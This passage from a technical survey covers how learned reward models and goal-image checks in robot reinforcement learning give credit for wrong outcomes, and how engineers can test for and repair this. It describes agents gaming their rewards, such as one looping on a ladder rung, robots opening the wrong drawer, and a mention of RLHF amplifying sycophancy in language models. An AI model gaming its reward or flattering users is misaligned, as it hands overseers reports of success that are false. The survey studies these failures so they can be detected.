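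Even a modest advantage for the wrong outcome can reverse the effect of training. If the wrong outcome earns 1 and the right one 0.8 under the policy from the table, true success rises from 17% to 35% at $1/\beta=3$, then falls to 14% at 10 and 2% at 20. Reported success rises throughout. When true success peaks, the robot already places the wrong block in 52% of attempts.

Agents do settle for states that merely resemble the goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent whose training implicitly rewards similarity to the goal in a learned representation. The agent headed for the closest region of high similarity even when a shorter path led directly to the goal, and when it did reach the goal, it often detoured through that region. *Dejavu* (2025), which rewards a robot for matching retrieved images of past outcomes, warns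 that a robot can find a similar-looking pose and vibrate in place. To prevent this, it rewards progress towards the match and penalises idling. Without the penalty, success was about the same but episodes took noticeably longer.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more complete failure in a 2018 experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Under the learned reward, the agent could earn credit for reaching the top rung again and again, whereas finishing the level would have ended the rewards. The trained agent stayed on the rung indefinitely.

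### Success and failure rising together

The most detailed experiments on this problem compute rewards from a written instruction and a video instead of a goal image. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned robot policies on such rewards. They determined what the robots had done from the simulator's record of object positions, which the reward models did not receive.

In Luo and colleagues' main task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a "wrong-object failure" is a failed attempt that pulls it more than 20 mm further out. Each training run lasted 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and they then tested the policy on 512 new attempts.

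They used two reward models. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained the first on more than a million recordings, including many failures. Robometer reads eight video frames and estimates the probability of success. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained the second on about 45,000 scored episodes, and it rates an attempt from 1 to 5. As a control, Luo and colleagues ran the same training with a reward for how far the middle drawer had actually opened. Starting from 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-object failures, the changes in percentage points were:

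| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with a cost per step | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Measured opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The task, starting policy and training method were the same throughout, so the learned rewards caused the extra failures. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control (95% interval about ±4 points). Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

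The version with a penalty per step is Liang and colleagues' own method for training robots. It applies the penalty at every step until Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In drawer attempts from a related experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes passed that test. The failures also passed sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore incurred a smaller total penalty, as in the example of the nearer blue block.

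Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment from another starting policy and compared each attempt before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 189 attempts changed from other kinds of failure to wrong-object failures, and 302 changed from those other kinds to successes. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed from wrong-object failure to success. Training mostly turned attempts that had achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, sometimes the wrong one.

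The simulation-trained policies then ran on a real Franka arm, with 120 attempts per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the measured opening. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, a rise small enough to be chance, and to 20.0% with the measured opening.

### Why the reward model looked accurate

A standard measure of a reward model's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

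The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer separated successes from those other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914\approx0.850$$

A reward model that always scored wrong-object failures above successes would still reach 0.76 if it did as well on the rest. Easy failures can make up so much of a test that the result is weak evidence of how a model handles the hard ones.

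Wrong-object failures can become more common even when they score lower than successes. When optimization is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the formula implies that an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures had an average reward of 0.61, below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall average of 0.32. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same condition to language models that agree with users more after training on human preferences.

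Those averages imply about 0.18 for the remaining failures. With $1/\beta=2$, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Share before | Average reward | Multiplier $e^{2r}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

After the real training, the shares were 27% success and 25% wrong-object failures. The agreement in size is partly due to the choice of $1/\beta$, but no positive value of $1/\beta$ would make success rise while wrong-object failures fell early in training.

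Luo and colleagues made a more careful calculation by reweighting the 512 initial attempts individually, with $\beta$ set so that the average reward rose by as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Over eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The predictions may have been too low because reweighting can only redistribute probability among things the initial policy already does, while training can produce new behaviour.

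Strong optimization can also reduce success. In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences, each steering the policy differently. In two of the drawer runs, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. The highest-scoring sequences mostly led the policy to open the wrong drawer, so concentrating on them had the same effect as in the example with rewards of 1 and 0.8.

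Across the drawer settings that used Robometer, the gap between the average reward of wrong-object failures and the overall average reward had a correlation of 0.80 with the later change in those failures. The AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change.

In the RoboReward paper, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 in three simulated tasks between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of policies trained on it. This is compatible with the drawer experiments, despite the apparent conflict, because Lee and colleagues measured only success. A more accurate reward can produce more successes and still increase one particular kind of failure. Success rose in the drawer experiments too.

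### Predicting the failure before training

The formula needs only attempts by the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it by predicting results in advance. In their second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the target, so the scores to compare were those of these two outcomes.

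Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. With a decoy that was nearly the same red as the target, this position effect was larger than the effect of choosing the right cube. These were the predictions and results:

| Arrangement | Average score, target stacked | Average score, decoy stacked | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
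|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | more | 20%, 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | no increase | 18%, 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.67 | about 0.45 | no increase | 18%, 0% |

Swapping the two cubes was enough to make the reward teach the right task instead of the wrong one. In the last row, Robometer correctly gave the blue decoy low scores. The policy chose the same position whichever decoy was present, so training with the blue one also eliminated errors with the near-red one. An engineer who tested only the second or third arrangement would have concluded that Robometer could tell the cubes apart well enough.

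Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that engineers can run before training. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, whereas a single training run uses 5,040. It was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. On videos of the real robot, wrong-object failures had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, which also predicts the increase.

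The hard part of this check is deciding which outcomes compete with each other. With the target in the second position, stacking the decoy scored 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. Someone comparing those two numbers would have predicted that training would produce more wrong stacks, but it removed them all. Luo and colleagues knew to compare decoy stacks with target stacks because they had seen how the initial policy chose its cube. The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label.

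### Removing the credit for the wrong object

Wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policies trained on Robometer moved away from their starting point, so milder optimization, such as stopping early, limits the increase but doesn't prevent it.

A stricter success threshold can sometimes help. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge robot videos and found that its yes-or-no answers too often counted failures as successes. Accepting a video only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. But with Robometer's recipe on the drawer task, wrong-object failures still had better returns than successes when the threshold was moved from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7.

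Luo and colleagues had more success with a reward that ignores objects the instruction doesn't mention. After each attempt, they restore the simulator to its state at each of the eight video frames, put the unmentioned objects back where they started, and re-render the frames. Robometer then scores the edited video. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the edited video shows that drawer in its starting position, and the attempt no longer looks like progress.

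This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes fell from 0.64 to 0.61. With $1/\beta=2$, the formula then gives 32% success and 11% wrong-object failures. The measured rates were 31% and 16%, about the same as with the control reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong stacks. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original score.

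Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from moving them back. Giving no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved more than 1 mm was much worse. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved further than that, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair works without labels but needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene. It also deliberately makes the reward invariant to everything the instruction leaves out. A robot that opens both the middle and upper drawers gets full credit, even if the person wanted the upper one left alone.

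Luo and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on 384 attempts labelled with the simulator's help and used its output as the reward. With their second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures didn't increase.

### A missing feature or a misread instruction

The wrong drawer and the blue block can produce the same pattern in training for different reasons. Luo and colleagues looked for the cause by scoring the same videos with different instructions. Robometer's average scores were:

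| Instruction | Middle drawer opened | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer evidently distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer preferred the other videos even more strongly, when it should have preferred those in the last column. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Both models fail to connect the words "middle" and "top" with the right drawers.

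A model could make this mistake even if its internal representation recorded which drawer had moved. In that case, training examples that show the same action on another object, which Luo and colleagues recommend, could teach it to use that information. The representation might instead have lost the drawer's position. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but a probe for which drawer moved would help.

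A goal-image agent is given a photograph showing which drawer should be open, so it has no words to misread. It scores the wrong open drawer as a success when its encoder erases or underweights the difference between that photograph and a picture of the wrong drawer open, or when the success threshold is too loose.

Other errors by reward models look more like missing visual detail. Lee and colleagues give three examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics. The model scored a robot that was supposed to pull out a drawer 5 out of 5 when the drawer stayed closed and 2 out of 5 when the drawer opened. It also gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. When they asked the model to describe the failed drawer attempt, it identified the objects correctly but reported a grasp and a pull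 that the video didn't clearly show.

Such errors were costly when Lee and colleagues used the models to train a real robot. Each entry is the success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Liang and colleagues counted the false positives during training on another real robot, which had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The smaller 4B version of RoboReward correctly identified 6 successes and wrongly reported 45, so 88% of the successes it reported were false. It often gave full marks when the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer correctly identified 18 successes and reported no false ones. The robot's true success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and, despite the false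 positives, to 55% with RoboReward.

In a longer task, the robot had to put a corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the corn landed near the pot, which let the robot move on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20%. With Robometer, the success rate rose to 70%.

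Robometer's success test accepted no failures with the bowl, but it accepted most wrong-object failures with the drawers. Liang and colleagues had trained it to reject videos paired with instructions from other tasks. Many of those mismatches probably involve different scenes or actions, so a model can reject them without learning which of two drawers an instruction refers to.

Two earlier papers suggest that rewarding failures does more harm than failing to reward successes. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly flipped rewards in a task with image goals. The agent's performance dropped sharply as more failures were rewarded, but much less when successes went unrewarded. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found the same asymmetry for agents that follow written instructions.

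The reweighting formula doesn't predict this asymmetry. Rewarding 10% of failures at random and withholding reward from 10% of successes both narrow the gap in average reward between successes and failures from 1 to 0.9. The asymmetry probably arises because successes are rare early in training. If 5% of attempts succeed and 10% of failures are also rewarded, about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. If reward is only withheld from 10% of successes, every rewarded attempt is still a success.

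The reweighting argument also applies fully to goal images, because the formula uses only each outcome's initial frequency and reward. An engineer could run the same check with latent distance as the score, by measuring whether wrong-block attempts end closer to the goal image, on average, than the attempts they compete with. The re-rendering repair is harder to apply to goal images. An instruction to open the middle drawer names one object, so the software can identify which others to put back. A photograph shows the red block, the tray and everything around them, so someone must specify which objects matter before the software can determine what to reset.

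## Testing which features a representation ignores

An engineer can test for over-invariance before the robot does any work. The engineer starts with a scene the person accepts, changes one feature, takes another picture and measures how far the embedding has moved. This requires a list of features the person might care about, such as the block's colour, its position and which way its label faces, and a list of features that shouldn't matter, such as the arm's pose and the lighting.

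### Changing one feature at a time

The engineer photographs the accepted scene to get the goal image, then photographs it again without touching anything. The latent distance between the two images shows the effect of camera noise.

Next, the engineer moves the block a little at a time until the person says the task is no longer done, and records the latent distance at that point. This is a harder and more useful test than putting the block on the floor, because small errors are usually the easiest to miss. A few larger errors are worth measuring too, since latent distance can shrink again as states move farther apart, as it did in Singh's two-room task. If the only blocks available are red and blue, the engineer can't change the colour gradually and swaps the blocks instead.

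For irrelevant features, the engineer makes the largest change that the person would still accept and the robot is likely to encounter. Harmless changes can add up, so some pictures should combine several of them.

Repeating this in different scenes gives two sets of distances, and no single threshold works if they overlap. Suppose that the threshold is 0.6 and that harmless changes give distances of up to 0.40. With a probe for each feature, the results might be:

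| Unacceptable change | Latent distance | Can a probe read the feature? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the floor | 0.80 to 1.10 | Yes | None needed |
| Block hanging off the tray | 0.45 to 0.55 | Yes | Lower the threshold to about 0.42 |
| Blue block instead of red | 0.15 to 0.25 | Yes | Use a new distance on the same embedding |
| Label facing away | 0.02 to 0.05 | No | Use another encoder or another sensor |

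A lower threshold would reject the overhanging block, but it can't reject the blue block without also rejecting some harmless changes, because those move the embedding farther than the blue block does. If two pictures of an untouched scene also differ by 0.02 to 0.05, turning the label has no measurable effect on the embedding.

Metric leverage, the measure Hu and colleagues use, averages over random pairs of images, whereas this test measures specific changes close to the goal, where false successes happen.

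In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of the test on four world models. They re-rendered a simulated kitchen scene with only an object moved by 4 cm, or with only the robot's hand moved by 4 cm. They then divided the squared change in the embedding from moving the object by the squared change from moving the hand. A ratio of 1 would mean that both errors count equally in planning. The highest ratio was 0.30, for SpecWM, which favours embeddings that change smoothly over time. The ratio was 0.10 for a model trained partly to infer the robot's actions.

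### Checking the distance against a probe

The model with the ratio of 0.10 nevertheless did better at the kitchen tasks, succeeding 89% of the time against SpecWM's 66%. Masip and colleagues found that success in the kitchen depended on how precisely a probe could read the objects' state from the embedding. The four models succeeded 89%, 82%, 66% and 7% of the time, with probe scores ($R^2$) of 0.57, 0.45, 0.42 and −0.61. On Push-T, by contrast, ranking the models by the block's weight in the distance matched their ranking by success, while ranking them by probe score did not.

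So neither measurement can replace the other. However, these success rates describe a planner moving towards nearby predicted subgoals, which is a different task from judging a final picture. A robot that can't locate a bowl will probably fail before there is anything to judge. The distance directly affects that final judgment, however well a probe can read the feature.

A probe can also score well by relying on a feature that is correlated with the one being tested. The robot's hand is often close to the object it is moving, so a probe could predict the object's position from the hand's. Masip and colleagues therefore predicted the object's state from the hand's position first, and trained the probe only on what was left over. For colour, an engineer can test the probe on scenes that break the usual pairings, such as a blue cube when most cubes in the training pictures are red.

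When a probe succeeds, distances between its outputs can replace the latent distance, as in Singh's repair of the two-room planner. Singh needed only 350 images to train the probe, and distances between its position estimates correlated at 0.99 with the true distances, compared with 0.43 for the raw latent distance. The probe's average error was 1.72 units in an arena where positions could be more than 150 units apart. That is accurate enough for steering, but stopping the agent within one unit of the goal would require a better probe.

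A failed probe is weaker evidence, so the engineer should try a more flexible probe with more training examples before replacing the encoder. If accuracy stays at chance, the engineer can treat the feature as erased for practical purposes, because they don't know how to build a distance measure that uses it.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent rejects the wrong block in all 60 trials. If its true rate of accepting the wrong block is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$. The largest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

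$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx0.049$$

The engineer can therefore be 95% confident only that the false-success rate is below about 5%. One false success in the 60 trials would raise this limit to 7.7%, and three would raise it to 12%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials without a false success.

These limits apply to one feature. If the engineer spreads 60 trials evenly over ten features, each gets six, and from six clean trials the engineer can only conclude that the rate for that feature is below 39%. An agent that accepts the wrong colour one time in five would pass all six colour trials 26% of the time. Pooling results across features hides a weakness on any one of them, as Robometer's good overall accuracy hid its near-chance accuracy on wrong-object failures in the experiments of Luo and colleagues.

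Any of the ten limits could be wrong, so to be 95% confident that all ten rates are below 5%, the engineer can allow each limit a 0.5% chance of error. This requires 104 clean trials per feature, or 1,040 in total.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. Sixty frames from one video of a blue block are closer to one trial than to sixty, because the lighting, background and block hardly change. A trial also counts towards the colour limit only if the colour is wrong. If the robot runs 60 ordinary tasks and picks up a block of the wrong colour in three of them, the engineer has only three trials that test colour.

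The limit applies to how often the agent accepts a blue block once one is on the tray. The number of false successes during use also depends on how often the robot puts a blue block there, and training can raise that number even if the encoder doesn't change.

Tests that change one feature at a time can miss errors that the agent accepts only in combination. A smaller block standing closer to the camera can look the same size as the right block in the right place, so the agent might reject either error alone but accept both together. Ten features have 45 pairs, so testing every pair 60 times would take 2,700 trials. An engineer would more realistically test only the pairs whose effects seem likely to cancel out.

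### Searching for features that nobody listed

The test can't find a feature that isn't on the list. Another approach is to start from the embedding and look for different images that share it. Researchers call such images metamers, a term from the study of colour vision, where two physically different mixtures of light can look identical.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network in which they could compute metamers exactly. Their network, $F$, turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, so they could run it backwards to recover the image. This is impossible with an ordinary classifier, which discards information at many layers. The first numbers in the list, $z_s$, are the class scores (10 for handwritten digits, 1,000 for ImageNet). The classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$.

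Take the scores from one image, $x_1$, and the ignored numbers from another, $x_2$, and run the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{met}}=F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\,z_n(x_2)\big)$$

The classifier must give each new image exactly the same class probabilities as $x_1$, but the new images looked like $x_2$. Jacobsen and colleagues could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores, for both digits and ImageNet photographs.

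The network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a standard network of the time. It misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet test images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. Adjusting the pixels of one image over 3,000 steps, until its scores approximately matched another image's, produced similar results in an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

### Why a good classifier can ignore so much

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, which rewards the network for giving the right label a high probability. Let $y$ be the label. Because the network loses nothing, the information that the image carries about the label splits into two parts:

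$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)$$

Training increases the first part, the information the scores carry about the label. Once the scores predict the label, the second part, what the ignored numbers add to the scores, is zero, even if the ignored numbers would also identify the digit on their own. Lowering the loss therefore doesn't require moving that duplicate evidence into the scores. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the ignored numbers alone, it misread 0.34% of digits, compared with 0.39% for the original classifier.

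Ignoring duplicate evidence does no harm until the evidence the network uses goes missing. In one experiment, each training image had an added bright pixel whose position revealed which digit the image showed. An ordinary network made no training errors, but misread 74% of the digits when the pixel was removed.

Their remedy trains the two classifiers against each other:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\ \big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid z_s)+\log q_\phi(y\mid z_n)\big]$$

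The second classifier, $q_\phi$, is trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while the main network is trained to predict the label from the scores and leave no information about it in the ignored numbers. The full version adds a term that encourages the scores and the ignored numbers to be independent. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if the ignored numbers carry no information about the label, the scores keep all the information about it under certain changes to the images, such as removing the pixel.

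In the bright-pixel test, the new loss cut the invertible network's errors from 57% to 35%. It also raised the second classifier's error on ordinary digits from 0.34% to 27.7%. The researchers take this to mean that most of the label information had left the ignored numbers, which seems too strong. Identifying a digit takes about 3.3 bits, and by a standard bound (Fano's inequality), the ignored numbers must still hold at least 1.6 bits for a classifier to be right 72% of the time. The theorem's condition was therefore far from met, although the new network's metamers changed only a digit's style and no longer turned it into another digit.

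The remedy also depends on the labels. If every training label is just "block", the labels don't train either classifier to detect the block's colour.

### Metamers that people can't recognise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to ordinary networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's activity at a chosen layer matched its activity for a real photograph. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories.

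Metamers from early layers mostly resembled the original photographs. People classified metamers from the last layers with accuracy close to chance, although the networks classified them as well as the originals. This happened in all ten image classifiers tested, including five trained on larger datasets. SimCLR and three other encoders trained without labels gave similar results, so training on labels can't be the only cause.

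Training on images altered to fool the network made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as photographs. Feather and colleagues also found that when people couldn't recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either, so each network seems to have its own invariances that the task doesn't require. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that matching several convolutional networks at once can produce recognisable, natural-looking ones. An agent that also checked its result with a differently trained encoder might therefore catch some false successes, but not those involving a feature both encoders ignore.

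Most of these metamers look like noise, which makes them a weak test for a robot. A camera pointed at a tray will never record such an image, so an encoder could fail the test badly and still distinguish every scene the robot can produce.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, restricted the search to natural-looking images. They trained a generator to produce images from an embedding, then generated several from the same one. The embedding probably contains the features that stay the same across these images and lacks those that vary. Images generated from the projection head's output varied far more than those generated from the encoder beneath it. The encoder had kept the object's size and whether the image was in colour. This supports measuring latent distance before the projection head.

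A generator may fail to use a feature that the embedding contains, which makes the feature look erased. It may also make an erased feature look stored by filling in whatever was common in its training images. For example, if nearly every block in those images is red, it will draw red blocks even from an embedding that contains no colour.

### What newer encoders keep

Recent work decodes images from newer encoders, mostly to build image generators. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) compared layers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Decoding the last layer instead of an earlier one lowered the usual measure of pixel accuracy from 30.25 to 19.87 decibels, which means roughly eleven times the squared error. In an example with DINOv2's last layer, the decoded picture showed a hat in the wrong colour, much like the mistake with the blue block. A probe for the hat's colour would show whether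 the encoder had lost it or the decoder had failed to reproduce it.

Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, note that a decoder can use DINOv2's patch features to accurately reconstruct images like those it was trained on, but can distort the colours of less familiar images. A robot's workshop may well be unlike those training images. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) trained the same kind of generator on DINOv2 features and on CLIP features. The pictures generated from DINOv2's features looked more like the originals. Using a less blurred input image helped much more with DINOv2 than with CLIP, whose features seemed to hold the same limited information at every level of blur.

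Altering an image's pixels until its embedding matches another image's doesn't reliably show which features the encoder ignores. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) altered photographs until each one's embedding nearly matched that of an unrelated image. The method worked for every image they tried, on encoders including CLIP and ImageBind, with changes too small for people to notice. Such a match doesn't show that CLIP ignores the difference between the two subjects, because the unaltered photographs have clearly different embeddings.

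An engineer with a simulator could avoid this problem by searching over the scene's settings instead of its pixels. The search would vary the objects' colours, shapes and positions to find scenes that differ a lot from the goal but have a small latent distance to it. Each match would be a scene that could occur, and the person could compare its picture with the goal's and say whether the difference matters.

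### Which sensors reveal a false success

These tests happen before the robot is in use. Afterwards, something other than the original success check has to catch the false successes they miss. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured how well two kinds of sensor data reveal such failures in two simulated tasks. In one, two robot arms pass a cube between them, and in the other they insert a peg into a socket.

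Bedi varied the objects' positions, angles and friction so that some attempts failed naturally, and kept 500 attempts per task that a simple check on the robot's joints had marked as successes. The simulator's record showed that 48% of the cube attempts and 32% of the peg attempts had actually failed.

He then trained two detectors to find these failures. One used only the joints' velocities. The other used three numbers from the final camera image, namely the object's horizontal and vertical position and its area. The results on 150 held-out attempts per task were:

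| Task | Data | False successes caught | Real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | Joints | 97% | 97% |
| Passing a cube | Camera | 99% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | Joints | 65% | 81% |
| Inserting a peg | Camera | 94% | 99% |

The camera's advantage with the peg is large, but the test contained only about 48 false successes for that task. The camera missed three of them, so by the earlier calculation its true miss rate could be as high as 15%.

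Bedi warns that the joint results are optimistic. A failed pass changes the weight an arm carries, so it is an ordinary failure that a loose check had mislabelled. In the peg task, the scripted controller had access to the peg's true position and adjusted the arm's path to it, so the path contained information about the outcome.

The simulator also had no sensor noise. Early in the cube task, the average joint measurement was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. That gap of 0.001 was about as large as the spread within each group, so a detector could use it. If measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on the same scale, the spread would grow to about ten times the gap, and the gap would be nearly useless for judging a single attempt.

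Neither detector was designed to catch a block of the wrong colour. Swapping the red block for a blue one of the same weight doesn't change the joint readings. Bedi's camera detector finds the object by its colour, so it might register that the red block is missing, but only because Bedi had specified which colour to look for.

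## Letting the person say which features matter

Ana wants any block on the tray and Ben wants a red one, but both give the agent the same photograph. The agent needs more information to judge success correctly for both of them. Each could provide a few more photographs, rank some attempts, or say whether colour matters.

Feedback about which features matter can restore a feature that the encoder has erased only by changing the encoder itself. If the red and the blue block have the same embedding because an early layer dropped their colour, retraining only the last layer won't recover it. The retraining has to reach back at least to the layer that dropped the colour.

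Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 robotics papers and proposed a general score for how well a robot's representation $\phi_R$ matches the person's own, $\phi_H$. In simplified notation it is

$$\psi=-\min_F\sum_s\lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(s)-\phi_H(s)\rVert^2-\lambda\dim(\phi_R)$$

The matrix $F$ is the best linear translation from the robot's representation to the person's. The first term is therefore low when the robot's representation lacks something the person cares about, and the second penalizes each extra dimension. Their review concludes that more direct human supervision of the representation gives better alignment but takes more effort.

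This score is too lenient for an agent that judges success by distance, because it detects erased features but not underweighted ones. $F$ can multiply any coordinate by any number, so storing colour at a tiny scale doesn't lower an embedding's score, even though colour then barely affects latent distance.

### Several goal images

If Ben photographs several finished trays, a feature that differs between the photographs can't matter to him, since he accepts them all. Suppose there are ten irrelevant features with two values each, varying independently and at random. A given feature keeps the same value in all $k$ photographs with probability $2^{-(k-1)}$, which gives:

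| Goal images | Irrelevant features that still look relevant, out of 10 | Chance that none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 52% |
| 9 | 0.04 | 96% |

Real photographs usually vary less than this. If a lamp is on nine times in ten, it has the same setting in all five photographs 59% of the time, and photographs from a single afternoon may all share the same light. A person who varies things on purpose needs only two photographs, with every irrelevant feature changed between them, but it is hard to think of them all. Most people would think to move the tray but not the robot's arm.

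An agent that kept every constant feature might be too strict, but it wouldn't drop a relevant feature, because relevant features are constant in every success. But real agents don't have a list of features to cross off. *GORDON* instead averages the embeddings of the last frames of its demonstrations (25 for most tasks) and measures distance to that average. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is $+1$ or $-1$ and its average over the examples is $m$. The squared distances for the two values are $(1-m)^2$ and $(1+m)^2$, which differ by $4|m|$. For a relevant feature $|m|=1$, so the wrong value adds 4 to the squared distance. For a feature that varies at random, the average difference is 1.5 with five examples and about 0.6 with 25. Averaging therefore cancels much of the harmless variation, but it doesn't give any feature more weight. If the encoder stores the relevant feature at a fifth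 of the scale, the wrong value adds only 0.16.

The success classifier in *GORDON* uses the same frozen embeddings. Its training data count the last 3% of each demonstration as success and the rest as failure, and the agent gets a bonus when the classifier is confident enough. The effect was large on a task of opening a box and putting two shoes in it:

| Reward | Open box | First shoe | Second shoe | Whole task |
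|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 86% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance and learned bonus | 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| Distance and bonus from the simulator | 100% | 80% | 80% | 58% |

The learned bonus clearly improves on distance alone. Its advantage over the simulator's bonus may not be real, because results with the simulator's bonus varied enormously between training runs. The classifier's failure examples are all unfinished attempts, so its training data includes no box with the wrong shoes in it.

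More examples wouldn't help with shoes of the wrong colour either. *GORDON* describes each object by its type and the size and position of a box around it, and ignores colour by design. When the researchers recoloured the scene, its scores didn't change, while a baseline that used raw images began to score failures above successes. But this robustness also means that no classifier on top of the embedding can tell a red shoe from a blue one.

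*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* made up for the shortage of examples with data from other tasks. Its classifier estimates from an image whether a task is done. During training, the network takes a gradient step on a few successes from one task, and the loss measures how well the updated network classifies other images from that task, including failures. Repeating this over many tasks produces starting weights that can be turned into a usable classifier for a new task with one gradient step on five images of success.

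The researchers taught a real robot arm to arrange pairs of objects using 122 training tasks, each with about 25 successes and 45 failures. They put the arm in a random pose in every picture so that the network could learn to ignore it, even in a new task whose five goal images all show the arm in the same place. In a separate navigation task, the agent reached its target in 78% of 45 trials, compared with 44% using latent distance to the nearest of the five goal images and 33% using pixel distance.

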